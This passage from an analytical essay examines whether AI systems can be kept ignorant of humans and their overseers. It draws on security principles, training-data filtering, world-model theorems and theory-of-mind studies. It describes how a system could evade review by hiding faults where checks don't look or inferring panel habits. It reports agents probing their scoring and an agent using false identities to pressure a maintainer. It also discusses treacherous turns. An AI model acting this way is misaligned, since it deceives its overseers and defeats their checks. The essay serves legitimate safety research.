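Much of this sycophancy doesn't depend on who the user is. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same questions with many invented users. In 57.8% of cases, at least three-quarters of the users' profiles made the model sycophantic, and in only 5.5% did a quarter or fewer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long conversation with a different invented user also raised inappropriate agreement, though by less than three percentage points. A long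 exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points. A short profile of the wrong person had little effect in their tests, perhaps because they had written each message to suit one user.

The developers of the transit system therefore have a good reason to switch off memory for reviews rather than decide which facts about a member are harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that a system might do without user profiles when a task calls for factual correction. The drawback is that members have to repeat themselves.

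### Rules from computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the computer security principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the access their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs has the same form, since a faulty system cannot misuse knowledge it lacks.

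Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Under this rule, even an officer with a high enough clearance may read a file only if her duties require it. Organizations often enforce the rule with compartments, so that someone who works on submarines sees nothing about satellites.

In the 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned such rules into mathematics for the US Air Force. In their model, each user and each file has a level *L*, such as confidential or secret, and a set of compartments *C*. With *s* for the user and *o* for the file, the main conditions are

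$$\text{read: } L_s \ge L_o \text{ and } C_o \subseteq C_s \qquad\quad \text{write: } L_o \ge L_s \text{ and } C_s \subseteq C_o$$

An analyst with secret clearance in the submarine compartment can read a confidential report on submarines, but not a secret report on satellites. While she works at that level, she cannot write to a confidential file, because she might copy secrets into it that people with a lower clearance could then read.

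Software designers have a similar-sounding rule, the principle of least knowledge, which researchers at Northeastern University formulated in 1987 as the Law of Demeter. It requires each part of a program to interact only with the parts it is directly connected to. Under this rule, the transit system would send its design to a review program and receive a verdict, without requesting information about who sits on the panel. This makes programs easier to change, since the city could replace the whole panel without rewriting the design system. Although the rule does not protect secrets, it leaves fewer connections through which facts about the panel could reach the design system.

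### What the rules cover and what they miss

Developers can apply much of this directly. The design system needs soil surveys, budgets and travel data. Ordinary access controls can withhold what it does not need: the panel's minutes, a memory of past reviews and the code that tests its designs. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system deny access unless someone has granted it. For the transit project, that means listing what the system needs rather than everything that might reveal the panel.

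The Bell–LaPadula rules also show how this arrangement can leak information through the panel's verdicts. Suppose the developers put the panel's files at a higher security level than the design system. The system can then send designs up to the panel but cannot read the files. Strictly applied, the rules also prevent the panel from telling the system that it has rejected a design, because that would send information to a lower level. The developers need to make an exception for verdicts, and someone has to decide how much each verdict may reveal.

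A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit. If there are 64 equally likely places where the panel might fail to look, the system needs at least six decisions to work out which one the panel misses, and probably many more. If the city publishes the votes of five members separately, each review can reveal up to five bits. Written reasons can reveal far more, but without them the system may not learn what was wrong with its design. The developers could have an engineer rewrite the reasons as technical requirements, such as "the tunnel must stay dry in a flood of this size", which reveal little about who objected.

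These security rules control access to records, but a learner can infer facts that it never read. Database designers know a small version of this problem. If a department's nine employees earn £40,000 on average, and the average rises to £41,000 when a tenth joins, anyone who can see the averages can calculate that the newcomer earns £50,000 without opening her file. A system that sees hundreds of verdicts can likewise infer the panel's habits, and access controls would record nothing unusual.

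It is also harder to remove knowledge from a trained system than to revoke access to a file. An administrator can prevent further reading by revoking access, but if developers have already trained a system on the minutes, whatever it learned from them stays in its network.

### Hiding a method and hiding a key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machine and its instructions. Only the key should need to be secret, and users should be able to change it at will. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of this in their own principles, arguing that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the design. A public design also lets outsiders find its faults.

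Christiano objected in 2021 that withholding facts about people comes close to "security through obscurity", the engineering term for relying on secrecy to protect a system. The withheld facts stay the same while the AI gets better at working things out, so the protection weakens with each improvement, and the developers may not notice when it fails. He also pointed out that some information will always leak, because the things people make reveal how they think. He thought moderate leaks might be acceptable, but they would make him uncomfortable.

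Christiano did not reject secrecy altogether. He sometimes hoped that developers could include other AI systems in training, making the process too complex for the AI being trained to predict how its overseers would answer. Developers could improve those systems as the AI in training improved. He compared this to hiding a key, or to having more computing power than the attacker, rather than hiding how the lock works.

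His objection is convincing against a plan that would fail as soon as the system learned the facts, but weaker against using secrecy as one precaution among several. A bank can buy a safe whose design is public and still keep its guards' schedule secret. Keeping the schedule secret would be a mistake only if it led the bank to buy a worse safe.

Some facts about overseers resemble the rota or a key more than others do. A fact resembles a key if the developers can change it easily and the system cannot work out the new value from the old ones.

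| Fact | Can the developers change it? | Can the system work it out? | Like a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this design the panel will check, drawn by lot after the design arrives | Yes, every time | No | Yes |
| Which members will review this design, drawn by lot from a large pool | Yes, every time | Only the odds | Mostly |
| The invented cities used in the final test | Yes, with some work | Partly, if they resemble earlier ones | Partly |
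| The panel's general procedure | Slowly | Probably, from published standards and past verdicts | No |
| One member's tastes and blind spots | Only by replacing her | Probably, from her past decisions | No |
| Mistakes that nearly everyone makes | No | Yes, from almost any text about people | No |

Suppose a design report has 40 sections and the panel has time to recalculate ten. If it always recalculates the first ten, a system that knows this can put a fault in section 11 and nobody will find it. If the panel draws ten sections by lot after the report arrives, a fault in any one section has a 25% chance of being among them. That stays true even if the system knows exactly how the lottery works. If eight reports each contain one such fault, the chance that the panel checks at least one of the faulty sections is

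$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

A lottery stops the system from choosing a safe place for the fault, but it doesn't help the panel recognize a fault when it looks at one. Drawing members by lot also stops the system from flattering a particular member, but the system can still exploit a mistake that everyone in the pool would make. Developers can therefore keep some facts about their overseers secret over time, but not the blind spots that all the overseers share. They need better checks to cover those blind spots, such as a simulation that does not misread charts.

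Keeping random draws secret also depends on ordinary security. METR reported that AI agents had tried to find out how their evaluation was scored, which suggests that capable systems may look for such facts. Making the draw after the system has submitted its work is safer than storing it in a file beforehand, because no result exists for the system to find while it is working.

### Removing text about oversight from training data

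A language model may learn how people check AI systems before anyone gives it a task, because researchers publish their methods on the web. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving such text out of the training data. It argues that to deceive competent overseers, an AI would need to know that it is an AI in training, what its overseers look for, how testing differs from real use, and roughly how tools for reading its internal activity work. Much of this information is in the training data, and an AI could hardly work it all out from nothing.

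The crudest version would drop the main forums for AI safety research and all machine-learning papers. The post's guess is that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material, and it argues that general ability would fall only slightly because the texts are a tiny share of the training data. One reader thought removing whole sites was too crude and suggested having a language model search the data for narrower topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. Some authors already put a marker called a canary string in their documents so that developers can find and exclude them, but this works only when the author cooperates.

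The post also answers several objections. One is that many developers hope to use AI systems for safety research, and a system that has read none of it would be a poor assistant. The post proposes training a model without this material, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching it the research under close supervision. Exact test procedures would stay secret even from these assistants. Another objection is that machine-learning papers may improve a model's general reasoning. The post calls this doubtful, at least for the forums, and argues that losing the benefit would be acceptable. A third is that a superintelligent AI could infer whatever is missing. The post responds that nobody knows this yet and that the precaution has little downside.

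That last reply is reasonable for a system that cannot search the web, but one with web access will find the missing papers if it looks for them. Developers would therefore have to limit the system's tools as well as filter its training data. They would also need to test what the filtered model knows about oversight, as another reader of the post suggested, to tell whether the filter had worked.

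Text about AI might also affect what a system tries to do. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) suggests that a model trained to predict articles about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals and better at getting around safeguards. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the suggestion about goals by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. For another, they kept everything and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations.

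Each model then received thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles and podcasts | Misaligned choices, questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

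Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, so Tice and colleagues recommend that over trying to remove everything harmful. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that filtered models kept their good behaviour better through further training, but the researchers withdrew that claim after a larger test did not support it.

These results are only indirect evidence about withholding facts about oversight. The filter removed text about AI in general, and the questions measured which action a small model picks, not whether it could evade a check. A direct test would remove only descriptions of how people test and monitor AI systems, then measure how often the filtered and unfiltered models can hide a fault from overseers who use those methods.

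Filtering could also do harm. A model in training may find a way to cheat its scoring rule even if it has never read about cheating. If it has never seen people describe such behaviour as wrong, it may be less able to recognize and correct the cheating.

Some researchers would rather keep sensitive text off the web than filter it out later. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends sharing new accounts of how AI might cause harm only with the people best placed to act on them. It concedes that independent researchers would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously, and that public discussion would no longer help to assess them. Kerckhoffs's principle avoids this problem, because more people can find mistakes in a method that is public. Keeping only the exact test questions private has much smaller drawbacks, because outsiders can still criticize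 the method, and developers can write new questions if the old ones leak.

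## Whether a capable system would come to model humans anyway

Withholding knowledge of people from a system helps only while the system doesn't learn about them anyway. Training may reward it for predicting people, or it may have goals of its own and learn about people because they control something it is trying to get. Researchers have also tried to prove that any sufficiently capable system must model its surroundings, which often include people.

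### What it is worth to predict people

Suppose the transit system has to choose between two plans. Plan A pays 10 if riders switch lines and 0 if they don't, while plan B always pays 6. If riders are equally likely to switch or stay, and the system can't tell which, plan A is worth 5 on average, so the system should always choose plan B. A system that can predict the riders chooses A when they are going to switch and B when they aren't. Its average is

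$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$$

The prediction is worth 2, so training that rewards higher scores will favour a model of the riders, even if nobody meant the system to have one.

The gain depends on how accurate the model is and how much the riders' choice matters. If the model's predictions are right with probability *q*, following them yields 5*q* + 3 on average, which is better than always choosing plan B only if *q* is above 0.6.

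| Situation | Best average without prediction | Average with perfect prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders switch half the time | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Riders switch 90% of the time | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Riders switch half the time, but plan B pays 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a system has to choose between two ways of proving a theorem, and a program checks the proof. Which one works depends only on the mathematics, so predicting people doesn't help the system, and training doesn't favour a model of humans. The theorems may still reveal a little about the people who chose them, but developers could avoid this by generating the theorems at random.

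### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the much more general claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a control tower that copes with snow and late aircraft. If the claim were true in the ordinary sense of "model", no system could run a transit network well without modelling its riders.

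Conant and Ashby call the state of the controlled system *S*, the regulator's response *R* and the outcome *Z*. They count a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*.

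If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it isn't one of the best, because it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If both responses lead to the same outcome, it needs only one. This proves that the simplest of the best regulators has one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions follow the system's states.

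Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that *h*, the mapping from states to responses, could give the same response to every state. For example, an operator who runs a train every two minutes, day and night, keeps the longest wait at two minutes whatever the riders do, as long as the trains have room. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the timetable is a model of the riders, although it contains no information about them. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one.

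*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones, so this version doesn't show that a good transit system knows much about its riders either.

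The blog post also offers a repaired theorem, which does require a real model but needs stronger conditions. For example, a system might watch riders in the morning, store as little information as possible, and learn in the afternoon which of many tasks it has to do. Suppose that whenever two mornings support different conclusions about the riders, the best decision differs in at least one possible task. To make the best decision every time, the system must then store exactly what a perfect statistician would have concluded about the riders from the morning's data. If all the possible tasks concerned tunnel linings, it would not need to store anything about riders.

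### Systems that cope with changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a system that is told what has changed in its surroundings but can't retrain. The paper proves that if the system still makes nearly the best possible decisions across a large enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what. The closer its decisions are to the best ones, the more accurate the model must be.

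One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what works. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof assumes that the system copes with changes to every relevant part of its surroundings, and that its own decision doesn't alter the surroundings that determine its score. Transit planning breaks the second assumption, since a new line changes where people travel. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, and that a system which copes with fewer changes will have learned a less complete model.

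### Systems that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues consider a system that can achieve many different multi-step goals in the same surroundings. They show how to work out what the system has learned by giving it either-or goals and watching which option it pursues.

Suppose we want to know what probability a system assigns to a crowd changing platforms after an announcement. We ask it to make 50 announcements and commit to one of two goals: the crowd moves at most *r* times, or it moves more than *r* times. A good system will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is low and "at most *r*" when *r* is high. If it switches when *r* is 30, it must be treating the probability as about 0.6.

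Let *P* be the true probability that an action has a certain result and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the system's choices. The error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *n* is the largest number of successive sub-goals the system can handle, and δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible system. If δ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best system would. When a result has a probability of 0.5, a perfect system that handles 51 sub-goals must have learned that probability to within 0.10, and one that handles 201 must have learned it to within 0.05. If the second system succeeds only half as often as the best system would, its error could be as large as about 0.07.

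For rare events, the bound allows errors that are large relative to the true probability. If the true probability is 1%, even the perfect system with 201 sub-goals could be wrong by almost one percentage point, so it might treat the event as almost impossible. A transit system could therefore handle many goals well without learning how riders behave in a once-in-a-decade flood.

A system that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect system of this kind give no information about the probabilities, because it only needs to identify the best action. In the example with two plans, it could learn "choose A on dry days" without learning how often riders switch. That rule still contains some information about riders, but much less than a system would need to plan a network over ten years.

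The theorem assumes that the system's surroundings are finite, follow fixed rules and are fully visible to it. Riders don't fit the last two assumptions, because their habits change and nobody can see what they believe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to surroundings that the system can only partly see, and to less general systems. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the systems failed completely at some goals.

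### Which features of people a system would have to model

None of these results implies that a capable system must understand people in general. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a model of only the things that affect how well the system's decisions turn out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. For instance, a system that designs train brakes needs little information about people beyond a limit on deceleration.

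The same reasoning applies to overseers. The theorems don't imply that a system must model a panel of overseers if a simulation scores its designs. But a system that keeps getting approval from changing panels must have learned something about how they judge.

A behavioural model might be enough for many goals, since the model that Richens and colleagues recover consists only of probabilities of what happens next, but coping with new situations may require more. Suppose riders avoid an underpass because they think it is dangerous. To predict how they would respond to brighter lamps and to a newspaper report about a robbery, a system needs to represent something that both would change and that works much like a belief.

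A system that would benefit from learning about people may still lack the data to do so. Richens and Everitt point out that a system cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one, but without the model it can't cope with changes in its environment. Developers can therefore keep a system ignorant of people, but it will then do poorly on tasks where people matter. If it does well on such tasks anyway, developers should conclude that it has learned about people from a source they overlooked.

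In principle, they could use either-or goals to find out what it has learned. This would be better at detecting a model of humans than at ruling one out because, as Richens and colleagues note, a system may know more than its choices show. For example, it might understand riders well but plan badly.

### Learning about people in pursuit of a goal

In the examples so far, the reason to model people has come from the task. A system with goals of its own could have a reason to model people even if its task doesn't involve them. Suppose a system that proves theorems has a goal of getting more computing time. Asking its operators for more is worth 10 if they agree and 0 if they refuse, while carrying on without asking is worth 6. These are the same payoffs as for the two transit plans, so if the operators are equally likely to agree or refuse, predicting their answer is worth 2.

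This argument holds only if the system pursues goals beyond its training task and can learn while in use. Training on theorems alone would not reward it for understanding operators who never affected its score.

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said he considered STEM AI, which learns only science and mathematics, the safer approach for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. He was thinking of a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can act against its overseers. A system that knows nothing about people would probably fail to carry this out.

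He was much more frightened of STEM AI that was far more intelligent than people. He thought it was reasonable to worry that such a system would have goals, though this was not certain. If it did, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn very quickly. If the system had been trained under human guidance, its developers could at least hope to have taught it to be helpful by then.

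Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on such a system forever. It would only have to work until people could use its technology for something safer, and they would eventually have to bring human values into the future anyway. His deliberately silly example was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains and run a vast network of simulated people who consult one another. Shah was willing to postpone the problem, though it worried him a little.

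The plan works only if the system can do enough before it becomes able to learn about people by itself. Garrabrant's example may not meet this condition, because he admitted that it might take intelligence far beyond the human level, which is where Shah expected the danger. Curing a disease or designing a better battery would take much less intelligence, but it is harder to see how either would make later AI systems safe.

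A sandbox could help keep the system ignorant of humans for longer. A more intelligent system can infer more from each clue, but it still needs clues. A system that receives only equations and a proof checker's results gets far fewer clues about humans than one that reads its operators' emails.

### Systems that build other systems

A system that has no model of people can also build something that learns about them, as Hubinger feared. Suppose engineers ask a brake-design system to write a program that adjusts a train's brakes by learning from each journey. Once in use, the program may learn how each driver behaves. Engineers who inspected the design system would find no model of people, because it only wrote a general method of learning.

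Hubinger notes that every proposal of this kind has trouble extending safety guarantees from a system to whatever it creates, but he considers the problem particularly serious for STEM AI. A system trained to want what its overseers want might at least try to give its creations the same goals, whereas one that is safe only because it is ignorant of humans can't pass on that ignorance to a program that will run among them. Developers would have to apply the same restrictions to everything the system builds, or allow it to produce only things that don't learn, such as a drawing of a brake disc.

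### Reasoning about agents in general

Even a system given no information about humans may come to reason about agents in general. Garrabrant was unsure which parts of being an agent, or of thinking about agents, would appear in any sufficiently powerful system, and he thought the answer could doom many plans.

One reason to expect a capable system to model humans is that it may already model itself. A system working on a hard problem has to decide what to think about next. If it does this by predicting its own later decisions, it has a model of one agent, and it might use the same model for others, including humans. Garrabrant suggested that a system might instead manage its thinking without representing itself, and that this might be enough for useful work.

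The theorems about world models don't establish whether a capable system would come to model humans. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof are simple navigation tasks with no other agent present, so a system could achieve them all without representing anyone else's choices. Richens and colleagues do suggest that a system with a world model can use it to reason about other minds.

A system can reason about agents without knowing anything about people. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has to anticipate an opponent trying to win, so it expects strong replies, but it learns nothing about what human players fear or overlook. A science system could likewise treat whatever keeps interrupting its calculations as an opponent that will make the best move available. This would be a crude psychological model of its overseers, built without any data about humans. It might be enough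 for the system to try to hide its work or prevent the next interruption, but it would be little help in writing a report that a tired panel will believe.

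## Whether the proposal still applies to systems trained on human text

In 2019, *Thoughts on Human Models* warned that training an AI on human text and video would make it more likely to develop human models. Developers have since trained the leading AI systems on such data. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that AI research would have looked more like his proposal if nobody had worried about safety, because researchers had originally just tried to solve problems. Shah thought that people would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing a scoring rule. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

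A developer who starts from a system trained on human text starts with a model of humans. Whether the proposal is still useful depends on how good that model is, whether anyone can remove it, and which tasks a system can do without it.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists often use a story to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to a green one. A child who says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard has kept track of what Maxi believes as well as where the chocolate is.

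Early results with language models conflicted. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Ullman showed that such success could be fragile. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. In many stories altered like this, GPT-3.5 failed to account for the change in the character's belief.

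Those models are now old, but the dispute continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many tests of belief attribution, but that simple changes to a test can still make them fail. A model may also correctly predict what someone thinks and then fail to act on that prediction.

A right answer can hide mistakes too. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

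To find such mistakes, the researchers asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories. They scored each list with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the listed beliefs that are correct, and *R* is the share of the story's relevant beliefs that the model listed. If a story contains ten relevant beliefs and a model lists 12, seven of them correctly, the model scores 0.64. The best model scored about 0.62. Models did better when they received the beliefs and only had to label them, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. The best model then labeled 86% correctly.

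Models had particular trouble deciding which facts each character knew. A deceiver needs this skill, because a lie has to fit what the victim has already seen. However, another language model wrote the reference answers, using a method that people had checked on 21 stories, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement between models.

### Games that require a model of the other player

Models may do well on stories because they have read many similar ones. To avoid this, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a word game played by two copies of a model. Each copy received a profession, and both had to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating.

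As an invented example, suppose a nurse and a sailor choose from "bandage", "anchor", "watch" and "house", and both always know who has been told what. If each knows the other's profession, "watch" is the natural choice, because nurses wear watches and sailors keep watch. If the nurse knows the sailor's profession but the sailor knows nothing about her, both should choose "anchor". If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the best choice, because it has nothing to do with either profession.

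Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second situation. Two players choosing at random would both pick the right word about 6% of the time. In the third situation, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Failures usually happened because a player chose the word that suited its own profession.

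This is good evidence that a leading model can keep track of who knows what, but weaker evidence that it can predict people, because its partner was a copy of itself with all the same associations. Gemini also wrote the ten sets of words and judged the models' reasoning, though the success rates did not depend on its judgement.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. In some runs, the researchers told the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

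| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About the same as chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The other models did worse. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of varying sophistication and did better than people.

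The first game also shows why good results are hard to interpret. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half when it predicted first, but its predictions were less accurate than guessing, so a better understanding of the employer cannot explain the gain. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the instruction to predict may have helped some models by making them less repetitive. Because the opponents were programs, these games measure reasoning about agents in general more than knowledge of human weaknesses.

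### Predictions, internal representations and a real attempt at manipulation

A system can predict people's choices or survey answers well without having a psychological model of them. Dezfouli and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues did so with behavioural models fitted to past responses. Researchers have therefore also looked inside language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied machine teaching). They gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion parameters and trained probes on the models' internal activity. The probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was really true. In Maxi's story, this would mean that the model represents the blue cupboard and the green one separately. The representations were more reliable in larger models and in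 models trained to follow instructions. Current systems are much larger, so they probably represent other people's beliefs at least as well, although finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that, during one of the institute's tests, used false identities to press a real software maintainer to approve its code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Inventing supporters only makes sense as a way to influence someone who cares what other people think, so the agent's plan drew on some knowledge of how people respond.

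That knowledge may have been fairly crude. Text about computer security describes many such tricks, and an agent could copy one without working out what this maintainer believed. The maintainer refused, so the attempt is not evidence that the agent could predict their response accurately. AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside these unusual tests.

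The incident weakens the view that manipulation by AI systems is purely hypothetical, but it does not show that keeping AI systems ignorant of people is the best remedy. AISI is responding with tighter limits on internet access and with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Even an agent that understands people well needs a way to contact them in order to manipulate them.

### Filtering a topic out of the training text

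The best evidence that developers can keep a language model ignorant of something comes from research on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones.

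The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When the models trained on filtered text judged possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on questions about the missing topic. Their performance on unrelated subjects was not noticeably worse. They also strongly resisted relearning the topic, even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

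Showing that the models lacked the relevant knowledge took some care. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Anyone trying to show that a system has no knowledge of people would face the same difficulty, as the dispute over false-belief stories suggests.

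Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Similarly, a transit system that had never read any psychology might still use an email saying that the panel never reads appendices. This can also be an advantage, because developers could give a filtered system a table of walking speeds and step heights when it needs them, without teaching it anything else about people.

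O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of a model's training text. Some knowledge of people is like this, such as the instructions in an interrogation manual. But a model can learn what makes people defensive, or what they overlook when tired, from novels, emails and arguments about football.

Filtering a topic out of training data is harder when the topic is common. Suppose, for illustration, that a collection has 500 million documents and a filter catches 99% of those on a forbidden topic. If the topic appears in 1% of the documents, the filter misses 50,000 of them, about one in 10,000 of what remains. Discussion of what people think and want might appear in 80% of the documents, in which case the filter would miss four million, about one in 26 of what remains. It would also remove 79% of the collection, so the model would probably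 be much worse at everything else.

Knowledge of people would also be easier to relearn than knowledge of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text on dangerous biology is expensive to collect, and mention a set of research materials on such topics that cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people is free and almost everywhere. A system that had somehow learned English without learning about people would start learning about them as soon as anyone trained it on ordinary conversations.

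A narrower filter might remove only manuals on persuasion and manipulation. This is feasible, but the benefit is uncertain, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to use techniques from psychology did not make them especially persuasive. Filtering may also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues describe 2025 work by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which removing toxic and other harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into misbehaving. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

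O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to a model's tendencies, such as rudeness, but not to precise knowledge. Manipulation involves both, because a system needs knowledge to find out what a person will fall for and a tendency to use that knowledge against them. Removing descriptions of manipulation might therefore make a system slightly less able to manipulate people, but also less able to recognize that it is doing so.

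### Removing knowledge after training

Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished one. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on the forbidden topic no longer produces its usual internal activity, while other text still does. At first this worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it even prevented models from using a passage that contained the answer.

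But the knowledge came back easily when the researchers trained the models further on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although this text was not about biology. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Earlier research by Jain and colleagues may explain this. It found that further training usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around them.

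This is a serious problem for developers who want to withhold human models, even if nobody is trying to undo their work. Suppose they suppress a language model's knowledge of people and then train it on transit reports. That ordinary training might restore the knowledge, and they would notice only if they tested for it again. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination withstood further training on the topic when the model was also given a passage containing the answer.

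Developers might instead try to locate and switch off the part of a model that stores its knowledge of people. In the 2024 experiment, probes found information about characters' beliefs in particular components of the network. But a model may also store that information elsewhere, or rebuild it from what is left. Many of these components may also help the model follow a story, interpret a pronoun or work out what an instruction means.

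No published experiment appears to have removed knowledge of human psychology from a language model and then measured how well the model could deceive or persuade. On a related question, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) examines whether training models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions, as developers often do, also damages their ability to understand other minds. It concludes that training can suppress these claims without damaging that ability, so such training is not a way to remove a model's knowledge of human psychology.

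O'Brien and colleagues' work suggests a possible direct test. Researchers could remove as much text about beliefs and motives as possible, then train one model on what remained and another on an equally large sample of ordinary text. They could test both models on altered false-belief stories and on hiding a fault from human reviewers, then measure how much ordinary conversation the filtered model needed to catch up with the other. If it needed only a few thousand pages, filtering would offer little protection for a system that reads its overseers' emails.

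### Systems that never learned from human text

Some AI systems never learn to model humans, so developers have nothing to remove. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from data about proteins, and AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Developers of such systems already do what the 2019 proposal describes, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

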